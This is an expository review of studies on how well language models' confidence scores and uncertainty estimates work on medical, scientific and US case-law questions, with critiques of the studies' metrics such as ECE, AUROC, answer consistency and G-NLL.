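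Marking findings as missing may also be harder for models than it sounds. Zhou and colleagues defined a diagnosis as uncertain when the patient's notes don't meet the official criteria for the disease. They gave five large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, published case reports with the true diagnosis and its criteria, and asked whether the evidence was sufficient. On 20 reports from PubMed Central, accuracy ranged from 45% to 65%, about what random guessing would achieve if the two answers were equally common. The sample is very small, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

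Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 70 billion parameters on 17,057 of the hospital notes, and these models got 80% to 90% of the case reports right. On the hospital notes, the F1 for recognizing uncertain cases rose from at most 0.102 before training to between 0.644 and 0.709 afterwards. For diseases left out of the training data, the F1 averaged 0.497.

### Telling vague questions from clear ones

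In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured vagueness without first asking for a diagnosis. Their benchmark, CV-MedBench, pairs questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedExQA with vague versions written by GPT-4o. The prompt allowed GPT-4o to leave out context, use less precise words or introduce a mild contradiction.

One question describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has had burning on urination for a day. She has no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. In the vague version, a pregnant woman feels pain while urinating, home remedies haven't helped and she seems generally okay. This leaves out the stage of pregnancy, which affects the choice of antibiotic, and the signs that the infection hasn't reached her kidneys. Two people checked 200 rewritten questions and judged 96% of them ambiguous.

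Liu and colleagues' detector, AU-Probe, reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. It takes the state $\mathbf{a}$ at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, from the layer that best separates clear and vague questions. It then calculates

$$\hat{u} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{a} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted the weights to 240 questions, labeling each question's clear version as 0 and its vague version as 1. They did not change the language model.

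AUROC in this study is the chance that a vague question gets a higher score than a clear one. It does not measure whether the model's answers are right. The ranges below cover four open models and all three question sets.

| Score | AUROC, vague against clear | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| AU-Probe | 0.89–1.00 | 1.1–1.2 |
| The model's own rating of how clear the question is | 0.44–0.83 | 0.7–1.1 |
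| Probability of the answer | 0.48–0.64 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.45–0.62 | 10–26 |

The comparison gives AU-Probe an advantage because the researchers trained it on this exact task, while answer probability and semantic entropy measure doubt about the answer. Of the other methods, only the clarity rating, which Liu and colleagues adapted from an earlier method, was also meant to detect vagueness.

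The near-perfect results may reflect the rewriting as much as the models. Rewriting cut the question about the pregnant woman from 95 words to 37 and removed the clinical vocabulary along with the facts. A detector could do well just by picking out short, plain questions, and the study doesn't report how well one would do using length alone. Training on one question set and testing on another doesn't rule this out, because GPT-4o wrote all the vague versions from the same prompt.

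Nahum and colleagues' results suggest that vagueness is usually much harder to detect. Their method has a model list possible interpretations of a question, then calculates semantic entropy over those interpretations instead of the answers. Its best version averaged an AUROC of 0.63 across three general benchmarks, which covered factual questions, questions about images, and database queries. They did not test a detector that uses hidden states, so part of the difference may be due to the method.

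AU-Probe does have some success with everyday language. A user tells Llama-3.1-8B, "I have a red itchy rash on my arm", and asks what to use. AU-Probe scores the question 0.82, above its cut-off of 0.5. When the user adds that the rash appeared after a new scented lotion and that there is no swelling or fever, the score drops to 0.39. This is a single example, though, and the clarified message is also much longer.

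AU-Probe's cut-off may not transfer to new subjects as well as its ranking does. On MedExQA, which was not in the training data, AU-Probe had an AUROC of 0.999 for Qwen2.5-7B but an ECE of 0.249. It scored almost every vague question higher than almost every clear one, but the scores were far from the correct labels, so a cut-off of 0.5 could misclassify many questions.

AU-Probe also needs access to hidden states, so it can't be used with commercial models that return only text. It assesses only how a question is worded, so it can't be expected to flag a wrong drug dose that a patient reports clearly and precisely.

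### Asking before answering

A vagueness score is useful if it leads the model to ask for missing details. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving four models only the vague versions of the questions. Whenever AU-Probe's score exceeded 0.5, they replaced the question with its clear original, as if the user had supplied the missing details. Accuracy, averaged over the models and question sets, rose from 51.3% to 60.7%. Accuracy reached 55.0% when they used the model's own clarity rating instead of AU-Probe.

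Every question in this test was vague, so asking for clarification was never a mistake. A system that asked about every question would have received the clear original version of each one and probably done at least as well as AU-Probe. The test therefore shows how much the missing details help, but not whether AU-Probe would spare users needless questions. The simulated users also always supplied exactly the details the exam writer had included. A real patient may not know which details matter, and in the rash example the system asked only for a general list that included age, symptom duration, medical history and medications.

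Even with AU-Probe determining when to ask for clarification, the models got 39% of the questions wrong on average. If AU-Probe detected nearly all the vague questions, as its AUROCs suggest, most of those errors were on questions that were complete. Clarification can't correct those errors, so the doctor would still need a score that detects gaps in the model's knowledge.

Tests that reveal information in stages account for the harm of waiting too long. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark, experts marked the earliest point at which each case contained enough information for a diagnosis. When models weren't told they could abstain, they made the vast majority of their diagnoses before that point. Telling them they could abstain led to far fewer premature diagnoses and more on-time ones, but also to many missed diagnoses.

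## Scientific and legal questions

Scientific and legal questions test confidence scores on different kinds of error. Unlike a patient's first description of a symptom, a physics problem usually includes every number needed to solve it, but the solution takes several steps, and an early mistake carries through to the final answer. A question about a court decision may need no calculation, but the model has to recall a specific fact about one case among many.

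### Two experiments on scientific questions

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on open-weight models. In one, up to 20 models answered with a single letter, and the researchers recorded that letter's probability. In the other, 12 models wrote 685,000 long answers, and the researchers calculated four confidence scores for the same stored answers. Generating new answers for each method could have introduced differences due to chance.

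| Question set | What it tests | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Factual recall in 57 subjects | One of four options |
| SciQ, ARC-Easy | Science facts and single-step reasoning | One of four options |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions that take several steps | One of four options |
| GPQA | Graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology, written to resist lookup | One of four options |
| GSM8K, SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | A number |
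| SciBench | College-level calculations with formulas and units | A number |

The long-answer experiment used 250 questions from each of these eight sets, or 2,000 in all. Twelve models answered every prompt ten times, and each multiple-choice question needed four prompts. This repetition produced many more answers, but a result for one model on one set is still only as precise as a 250-question test allows. Average answer length ranged from 286 tokens on SVAMP to 2,403 on GPQA.

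### Letter probabilities after instruction tuning

The single-letter experiment compared base models with instruction-tuned and reasoning models, mostly from the same families. Each prompt contained three solved examples, and the researchers rescaled the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to 1.

In most model families, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one answer letter. A base model might give its chosen letter 45% on one question and 90% on another, while the tuned version gives close to 100% on both. Müller and colleagues call this polarization. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after such training. In the new experiment, the pattern also appeared in several other families, and Mistral's models were the main exception.

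Part of the difference may come from the prompt. In a preliminary test of the chosen design, tuned models put 99% of their probability on the four letters, while base models put 24% there. Rescaling hides this gap, but a base model that put most of its probability on other text may have had weak preferences among the letters. A plainer prompt raised the base models' figure to 59% but lowered the tuned models' to 36%, so neither prompt suited both kinds of model.

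ECE can hide the collapse, just as it can hide nearly constant stated confidence, because in both cases it depends mostly on accuracy. Müller and colleagues therefore show a plot of the scores beside each ECE.

The same effect weakens one of their findings. ECE was much higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU, and they conclude that letter probabilities reflect uncertainty about facts but become unreliable when an answer depends on several steps of reasoning. But a polarized model's ECE would rise on harder questions simply because its accuracy falls.

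Polarized letter probabilities can still help in judging individual answers, although Müller and colleagues also conclude that polarization destroys their value for this. Suppose there are only two letters, and the chosen one leads by 5 logits on one question and by 10 on another. Its probabilities are 0.993 and 0.99995, which fall in the same bin on a ten-bin plot. Dividing the logits by 5 changes them to 0.73 and 0.88. Müller and colleagues argue that rescaling can't help because differences between such large leads are mostly noise. But GPT-4o's letter probabilities ranked its answers to medical licensing questions well despite clustering near 100%, so at least in that model the differences carried a lot of information.

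### Reasoning models from four companies

Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and the probability became concentrated on one answer letter, as it did in tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept comparing several options, and their letter probabilities stayed spread out. Their calibration was about as good as that of base models or better, but their reasoning traces were much longer.

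Müller and colleagues suspect that each company's training explains the split, though they had no access to training details. The two DeepSeek models support this explanation because they behaved alike even though one is built on Llama and the other on Qwen. However, the sample is small, with two reasoning models each from OpenAI and DeepSeek and one each from Mistral and Qwen.

Magistral's result also comes from an unusual procedure. The model almost never finished reasoning, so the researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence, written as if by the model, to the effect that it should now respond with a letter. The letter's probability still collapsed, which fits the idea of early commitment, but the added sentence may have contributed.

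### Four scores for the same long answers

In the long-answer experiment, the researchers presented each of the four options in a separate prompt, and the model reasoned about it and judged it correct or incorrect. This removes any bias toward option A. As a result, 595,000 of the 685,000 answers are judgments of a single option. Three of every four options are wrong, so a model that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time. The four judgments can also be inconsistent, since a model can accept two options or none.

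| Score | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Asks the model, after its answer, for the probability that the answer is right | A few high values dominate |
| P(True) | Asks the model to label its answer "True" or "False" and reads the probability of "True" | Most scores are near 0 or near 1 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Multiplies together a confidence for every token in the answer | Scores shrink toward 0 as answers get longer |
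| Answer consistency | Counts the share of ten answers that reach the same conclusion | Scores follow accuracy |

Stated confidence had no visible relation to accuracy in any instruction-tuned model. It tracked accuracy somewhat better in reasoning models, especially gpt-oss on GPQA and SciBench. The reasoning models' letter probabilities had collapsed, so the failure of one score doesn't predict the failure of the other.

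P(True) replaces the thousands of token probabilities in a long answer with one. But it is itself a two-option question answered by a single token, and it polarizes in the same way. The model labels its answer after writing a whole argument for it. In several models, P(True) was close to 1 almost every time, and the plots showed no useful relation to accuracy.

Claim-conditioned probability failed mainly because it multiplies the confidences of all tokens, which penalizes long answers, as the probability of a whole answer also does. Even if every token has a confidence of 0.999, a GPQA answer of average length scores only 0.09. The method also uses a small language model to compare alternative tokens, and one misjudged token can ruin the product. Words like "the" count as much as the result of a calculation.

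Claim-conditioned probability was designed for single claims within an answer, but Müller and colleagues multiplied it over whole answers. They tried extracting claims, but long scientific answers yielded tens to hundreds of them, mostly trivial and many dependent on one another. Their result is evidence against multiplying over a whole answer, but it doesn't show how well the method works on a single line of a derivation.

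### How good answer consistency really is

Of the four scores, Müller and colleagues found only answer consistency to be well calibrated. It tracked accuracy on both multiple-choice and calculation questions, and answers varied more on GPQA and SciBench, the hardest sets. This is encouraging because a model could in principle repeat errors in a long derivation as consistently as it repeats factual errors.

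For the multiple-choice sets, though, the design makes the score look better than it would be in use. Each of the ten answers gets a score equal to the share of answers that agree with it. If seven answers reject an option and three accept it, the seven score 0.7 and the three score 0.3. Only two verdicts are possible, so one of the groups must be right. When the answers split five to five, half are right, so a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated however little the model knows. For the same reason, the accuracies at 0.7 and 0.3 must add up to 100%.

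Suppose a model's answers split nine to one on every prompt, and the majority is right on 90% of prompts. Answers that score 0.9 are right 90% of the time and answers that score 0.1 are right 10% of the time, so the ECE is zero. The AUROC over all the answers is a respectable 0.74. But a user would take the majority answer, which always scores 0.9, so the AUROC over the answers that users would see is 0.5.

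Real models don't split the same way on every prompt, so actual results are surely better than this. Calculation questions also lack the built-in symmetry, because a wrong answer can be any number. But minority answers still count there, and they are easy to recognize as probably wrong.

The researchers summarize each model's results on each question set by correlating the score in each bin with the accuracy in that bin, counting every non-empty bin equally. This is a weakness when scores are polarized, because nearly all the answers fall in one or two bins and the handful in each of the others largely determine the correlation. A high correlation also doesn't prove calibration, since scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would correlate perfectly with accuracies of 30%, 40% and 50%.

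Temperature matters more than Müller and colleagues suggest. They argue that trying other temperatures would add little, because temperature mainly changes how much the responses vary. But answer consistency measures that variation, and a low temperature can make a model repeat the same wrong answer.

They left out semantic entropy because they considered it too computationally demanding for long texts. Where the answers reduce to two verdicts, it would have needed no extra computation and would have ranked the prompts by uncertainty exactly as the majority verdict's share of the answers does. With only two groups, the entropy depends only on that share.

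The study reports AUROC for completeness but evaluates the methods only on calibration. P(True) could therefore still help rank answers, despite its polarized scores.

### Physics errors that repeat

Consistency fails more obviously in an earlier physics study. *Testing Uncertainty of Large Language Models for Physics Knowledge and Reasoning* (Reganova and Steinbach, 2024) asked four models each of 823 multiple-choice questions 20 times and calculated the entropy of their answers over the five options. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The questions ranged from definitions to problems that take several steps.

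When the researchers plotted entropy against the share of wrong answers, every model produced a similar bell shape. Much of that shape follows from how entropy is calculated. An entropy of zero requires 20 identical answers, so they must be all right or all wrong. If half are right, the entropy can't be below 0.69 nats. The informative part is therefore how the questions with zero entropy divide between right and wrong. Most models were usually right when their answers agreed, but all of them also got some questions consistently wrong.

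The models differed most on calculations. GPT-3.5 got few of them right, and its answers varied a lot. Mixtral's answers varied little whether they were right or wrong. Entropy would therefore have detected many of GPT-3.5's mistakes but missed many of Mixtral's.

A model can make the same calculation error each time it answers a question. In one multiple-choice question, a 70 kg firefighter slides down a pole, accelerating at 2 m/s², and the model has to choose the force of friction. Gravity pulls with about 700 N and the net force is 140 N, so friction is about 560 N. But 140 N is also an option, and a model that multiplies mass by acceleration and stops there may pick it 20 times out of 20.

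Reganova and Steinbach told the models to reply with only a letter, so the models could not write out their reasoning. In the later study, the models reasoned at length before each verdict. This lets a model reason differently on each attempt, so a mistake in one attempt may not recur in the next. That may partly explain why consistency did better in the later study, but the two studies are hard to compare because the later one used newer models and a different scoring method.

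### Questions about US case law

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2-13B. These models are now at least three years old, so the error rates are out of date, but the study shows clearly how a confidence score behaves when a model is guessing about facts.

The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts. They asked 14 kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what its central holding was, and the models had to answer from memory. On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 did so 88% of the time.

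To estimate confidence, they took the model's answer at temperature 0, sampled ten more at temperature 1, and calculated the share of the ten that matched the first. This is sample consistency, except that the scored answer is not one of the ten samples, so its score can be zero. They scored only one answer per question, which avoids the inflated results that come from scoring minority answers as well.

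The table covers Supreme Court cases, with a few solved examples in the prompt.

| Question | GPT-4 wrong, % | ECE, GPT-4 | ECE, GPT-3.5 | ECE, PaLM 2 | ECE, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | 18.1 | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.998 |
| Which court decided it? | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| What is its citation? | 68.9 | 0.191 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.063 |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 79.9 | 0.454 | 0.347 | 0.142 | 0.454 |
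| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45.2 | 0.239 | 0.314 | 0.165 | 0.283 |
| In what year was it overruled? | 72.5 | 0.377 | 0.680 | 0.154 | 0.754 |
| Do these two cases agree? | 44.9 | 0.319 | 0.409 | 0.152 | 0.548 |

The second question is trivial for Supreme Court cases, because the citation in the prompt identifies the court. The model has to choose among 13 courts for appeals court cases and among 94 for district court cases.

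Asking which justice wrote an opinion produced some of the worst overconfidence. GPT-4 named the right justice about 20% of the time, and its average confidence was about 65% if it was overconfident at every confidence level. Dahl and colleagues attribute this to models over-reporting the best-known names. Llama 2 favored Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* opinion, and PaLM 2 favored John McLean. A model that falls back on a famous name does so in most of its samples, so their agreement can be mistaken for knowledge.

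Wrong citations can also be inconsistent. PaLM 2 got 99.9% of district court citations wrong, with an ECE of 0.001. It apparently invented a different volume and page number almost every time, so its consistency was as close to zero as its accuracy. A lawyer who saw the consistency scores would be right to ignore every citation, so the model was almost useless for this task despite its excellent ECE.

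### What the legal calibration figures hide

Pooled over the questions with known answers, the model that hallucinated least was not the best calibrated:

| Model | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

Dahl and colleagues infer that GPT-4's hallucinations are more likely to mislead users than those of PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5. That inference holds for users who read the raw scores. After the researchers adjusted each model's scores to fit its actual error rates, GPT-4 had the lowest ECE of the four, so a firm with a set of checked answers could remove most of its disadvantage. Llama 2's improvement is much less useful because the adjustment left all its scores below 0.3. Those scores are appropriate for a model that was usually wrong, but they give a lawyer few answers to rely on.

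ECE can depend heavily on the mix of questions, as it does when models are asked whether a court case exists. Every case in the main test was real. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 confirmed 99.9% of the district court cases and had an ECE of 0.004. In a separate test with invented cases, it also confirmed 96.8% of the fake ones. If it was just as consistent about those, its ECE on an even mix of real and fake cases would have been about 0.48. A lawyer checking a suspicious citation needs the model to tell real cases from fake ones, and the near-perfect ECE didn't reveal that GPT-3.5 couldn't. With solved examples in the prompt, Llama 2 made the opposite mistake and denied, with almost complete consistency, that any of the real cases existed.

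The paper's statement that the models were overconfident in all cases doesn't fit its own figures. A model that is only overconfident can't have an expected calibration error (ECE) above its error rate, because its average confidence can't exceed 100%. When PaLM 2 had to say whether appeals court cases existed, with no solved examples in the prompt, it was wrong 2.5% of the time but had an ECE of 0.182, so most of its calibration error must come from underconfidence.

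The results mostly do not support the other claim, that calibration was poorer for lower courts. In the tests with solved examples in the prompt, four kinds of question cover both the Supreme Court and the district courts, which gives 16 comparisons across the four models. ECE was higher for district courts in only six, and four of those were on the question of which court decided the case. GPT-4's ECE on authorship fell from 0.454 for the Supreme Court to 0.320 for district courts, even though it was wrong more often, probably because it had fewer famous names to guess and so its guesses varied more. The hallucination rate did rise, on average, from the highest courts to the lowest.

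The paper reports poor calibration on the more complex questions, but calibration did not always worsen with complexity. GPT-4 was worse calibrated on authorship, which the researchers class as a simple question, than on whether two cases agree.

### Repeated errors and false premises

Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for the hardest tasks, such as stating a case's central holding, so they asked each question twice at a temperature of 1 and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. GPT-4's answers about the central holding contradicted each other for 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals court cases, in samples of 100 each.

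The researchers were unwilling to treat agreement among a model's answers as a sign of truth. For example, when asked what happened to a case after the Supreme Court's decision, GPT-4 contradicted itself only 8% of the time. It tended to say that the litigation had ended there, but the Supreme Court sends many cases back to a lower court, so a good share of those consistent answers may have been wrong.

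A score attached to the answer can also miss a false assumption in the question. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the year in which a case was overruled, and the case never had been, it gave a year 53% of the time. When asked about a Supreme Court dissent that did not exist, it described one 69% of the time. People without a lawyer are especially likely to ask such questions. Even a well-calibrated score for the year would rest on the false assumption that the case was overruled.

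### Jurisdiction, date and disagreement

A legal answer can be right in one place and wrong in another. US appeals courts sometimes adopt conflicting rules on the same issue, and each rule binds the lower courts in that court's region. Suppose a model was trained on far more text about the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and gives that court's rule in ten answers out of ten, for a sample consistency of 100%. The answer may still be wrong for a client in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit. If some of the ten answers had given the Fifth Circuit's rule, consistency would have been lower, but the remedy would have been to ask where the client lives.

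Dahl and colleagues found that models hallucinated less about cases from the Ninth, Second and Third Circuits than about cases from circuits in the middle of the country. The models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential, so a circuit's prominence did not reliably predict how well they did. Among Supreme Court cases, hallucinations fell sharply for roughly the most-cited tenth.

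Accuracy also varied by date, with the models doing best on Supreme Court decisions from the second half of the twentieth century and worse on the oldest and newest ones. A model may keep repeating a rule that courts long followed but recently abandoned, much as it may repeat an outdated treatment guideline. Retrieval can supply the current decision, but Dahl and colleagues point out that the search has to distinguish binding sources from those that are outdated or from other jurisdictions. An overruled opinion usually matches the wording of a question as well as the opinion that replaced it. A check that tests only whether a source supports the answer would accept answers based on either opinion.

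Measuring calibration also requires known correct answers, and lawyers don't always agree on them. Dahl and colleagues avoided most disagreement by choosing questions with recorded answers and dropping unclear ones, such as those about decisions that a court reversed only in part. For questions about whether two cases agree, they kept only pairs that a commercial citation service had labeled clearly. Their results therefore apply to settled facts about cases, which are the easier part of legal work.

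On an open legal question, such as whether an old privacy statute covers a new kind of data, a score of 70% could mean that seven in ten lawyers would accept the answer, that a particular court would probably adopt it, or that the model gave it in seven of ten samples. A researcher could test the first meaning against a panel of lawyers and the second against later rulings. A lawyer advising a client usually wants to know how the court would rule, but sample consistency measures only how often the model gives the same answer.

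## Whether rankings from general questions hold on expert questions

Researchers usually develop uncertainty methods on general questions, because trivia collections contain thousands with known answers. A common warning is that the methods that perform best on general questions do worse on expert questions. This could mean that every method has a lower AUROC on expert questions, or that the ranking changes, so that the best method for trivia is no longer the best for medicine.

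A hospital choosing a method cares mostly about how the methods rank. If every method did 0.10 worse on expert questions, the hospital should still pick the same one, although it should trust the scores less. A study can show such a drop by testing one method on both general and expert questions with the same model and settings. Showing that the ranking changes requires testing several methods on both kinds of question, with at least two general sets, because the ranking might change with any new set of questions.

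### Trivia and biomedical questions in the same test

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on a biomedical question set, BioASQ, and four others covering trivia, Wikipedia articles, Google searches and school arithmetic. Six models answered 400 questions from each set, with one sentence per answer, and were given no supporting text. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

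BioASQ makes up only a fifth of these averages, so they don't show whether the ranking holds on expert questions. Semantic entropy could have tied with P(True) on BioASQ and still had the same overall lead, if it led by an average of 0.115 on the other four sets. The study does show that a classifier, which unlike semantic entropy has to be trained on right and wrong answers, did worse on a different set from the one it was trained on.

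*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports AUROC separately for TriviaQA, BioASQ and TruthfulQA, a general set built around common misconceptions. Its table covers five existing methods, all of which sample several answers. EigV uses the similarities among the answers to estimate how many different meanings they have, while lexical similarity compares only their wording.

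| Method | GPT-4, TriviaQA | GPT-4, BioASQ | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | Llama 2-70B, TriviaQA | Llama 2-70B, BioASQ | Llama 2-70B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| EigV | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
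| Lexical similarity | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

All five methods did better on biomedical questions (BioASQ) than on trivia (TriviaQA) with GPT-4, but four of the five did worse with Llama 2. The methods still ranked in the same order on both datasets with Llama 2, and the only change with GPT-4 was that two methods 0.004 apart on BioASQ swapped places.

The rankings changed most on TruthfulQA, which is not an expert set. EigV and lexical similarity were the top two methods with both models, and semantic entropy fell from first to last with GPT-4. Different grading may be part of the reason. A language model graded the answers to TriviaQA and BioASQ, while TruthfulQA answers counted as correct if they were similar enough to a reference answer.

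Most of these figures have margins of 0.03 to 0.05, so methods with close figures are effectively tied. Llama 2's figure for lexical similarity on TriviaQA also appears elsewhere in the paper's table, with the same margin, under a different method and measure. This may be a copying error, but leaving out lexical similarity doesn't change the order of the other four methods.

Farquhar and colleagues reported average scores for semantic entropy between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, including Llama 2-70B. The 2026 paper reports 0.66 and 0.60 for nominally the same method and model. The test procedure apparently affected the scores more than the change from trivia to biomedicine did.

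In the 2026 paper, LogTokU, a method that works from raw logits, lost its lead on medical questions, but there is no sign that medicine in particular was the problem. With Qwen3-32B, it led the other existing methods on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.75. On BioASQ it fell to 0.64, level with plain token probability. It also lost its lead on TruthfulQA, where both methods scored 0.66, so its TriviaQA score was unusually high.

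Other comparisons also found that rankings change even without expert questions. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), P(True) had the best average AUROC on TriviaQA, 0.69, but only 0.55 on TruthfulQA, where the paper's combined score reached 0.63. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods with four models on four general question sets, and no method was best throughout. Methods that use the listed options had a clearer advantage on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 question sets, none of them medical. They found that performance depended on the task type and the model, and that stated confidence varied especially strongly.

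### A consistent drop on MedQA

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, tested just one new method on five question sets, so their results bear on the drop in performance on expert questions but not on how methods rank. The method finds the concept the model is about to express and pushes the model's internal activity toward or away from it with increasing strength. The confidence score is the size of the smallest push that changes the answer.

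| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

AUROC was 0.04 to 0.15 lower on MedQA than on TriviaQA for all three models. The medical subject may not explain this gap, because AUROC was even lower on some other general sets. It was lower on TruthfulQA than on MedQA for two of the models, and lower on PopQA than on MedQA for Llama.

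MedQA was also the only multiple-choice set. SciQ's science questions are a fairer comparison with TriviaQA because both sets required written answers. The drop from TriviaQA to SciQ was 0.05 to 0.09.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues' trained confidence scores also point to the format, since they did no better on everyday multiple-choice questions than on MedQA.

### The case of G-NLL

The best-known example of a method that failed to transfer is G-NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the answer a model writes when it always takes its most probable token. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, derived it from a scoring rule that charges a model 1 whenever the outcome is not its most probable answer, $y^*$, and 0 otherwise. If the outcomes follow the model's own probabilities, the expected charge is $1 - p(y^*)$. Finding $y^*$ exactly would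 mean searching every possible text, so the method builds an answer one token at a time and takes the logarithm, which doesn't affect the order:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes this as an efficient estimate of an older measure, the maximum sequence probability. The estimate needs only one answer per question.

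On questions from trivia, Google searches and school arithmetic, G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method. It averaged 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the sampling methods. Testoni and Calixto found that G-NLL did poorly on clinical questions in both discrimination and calibration, which they contrast with its good results on non-clinical questions. It did somewhat better on the clinical questions with the reasoning model s1.1-32B.

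Those good results came mostly from short answers. Aichberger and colleagues had each model answer the same questions once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. The averages below cover three base models and three instruction-tuned models, and a language model judged all the answers.

| Models | Answers | G-NLL, AUROC | Discrete semantic entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Short phrase | 0.73 | 0.72 |
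| Base | Full sentence | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Instruction-tuned | Short phrase | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Instruction-tuned | Full sentence | 0.60 | 0.61 |

G-NLL's AUROC fell by about 0.10 when answers changed from phrases to full sentences, even though the subject stayed the same. In instruction-tuned models, the kind Testoni and Calixto used, G-NLL also lost its small lead. On the Google searches, its AUROC for full sentences was between 0.51 and 0.59 in all six models, so it can come close to guessing even on ordinary questions.

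Testoni and Calixto's clinical test put G-NLL at a disadvantage. They computed G-NLL over the whole written answer, while their version of semantic entropy counted only the chosen options.

Suppose a model gives its answer letter a probability of 0.99 and then writes 60 tokens of explanation, each with a probability of 0.95. Its G-NLL is 3.09. On another question, it gives the letter a probability of only 0.50 but writes 30 tokens of explanation, again at 0.95 each, and its G-NLL is 2.23. G-NLL ranks the second answer as less uncertain because its explanation is shorter.

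Dividing by length made results worse on general questions, where it lowered Aichberger and colleagues' average for full sentences from 0.62 to 0.55. As with perplexity, averaging dilutes the effect of the few improbable tokens. A better remedy is to score fewer irrelevant tokens. For reasoning models, Testoni and Calixto got more reliable token scores when they excluded the reasoning trace.

The calibration result has an even simpler explanation. Converting G-NLL back to a probability gives the probability of the whole text, which is close to zero for any long answer, whether right or wrong. Aichberger and colleagues did not test G-NLL's calibration.

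There is also direct evidence that G-NLL can work on medical questions. When an answer is a single letter, G-NLL is the negative logarithm of that letter's probability, so it ranks answers in the same order as the probability does. Bentegeac and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87 for letter probability on US medical licensing questions, and these also apply to G-NLL on one-token answers. They are about as high as G-NLL's AUROCs for short phrases on general questions, or higher.

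The long answers and the way of scoring them are therefore enough to explain G-NLL's failure. The clinical subject may also have a smaller effect, which can't be ruled out because nobody has compared G-NLL on short and long answers to the same clinical questions.

### Other ways to produce a drop

Accuracy is usually lower on expert questions, and with multiple choice, lower accuracy by itself reduces the AUROC because more of the right answers are lucky guesses. If a model guesses at random on 20% of four-option questions and gets the rest right, a score that perfectly identifies the guesses has an AUROC of 0.97. If the model guesses on 70%, the AUROC is only 0.82. With written answers, where guesses are rarely right, the AUROC would be close to 1 in both cases.

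Uncertainty methods can also score worse when a model is more accurate, because a strong model's few remaining errors may be the ones it repeats when asked again. This could be why GPT-4's scores were worse on TriviaQA than on BioASQ. Judging by the paper's precision figures, GPT-4 probably answered about nine in ten trivia questions correctly, and far fewer of the biomedical ones.

The choice of model can change how uncertainty methods rank, as well as how well they perform. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, while semantic entropy performed about the same. A trivia study with a 70-billion-parameter model and a medical study with a 7-billion-parameter one could therefore produce different rankings of the two methods because of model size alone.

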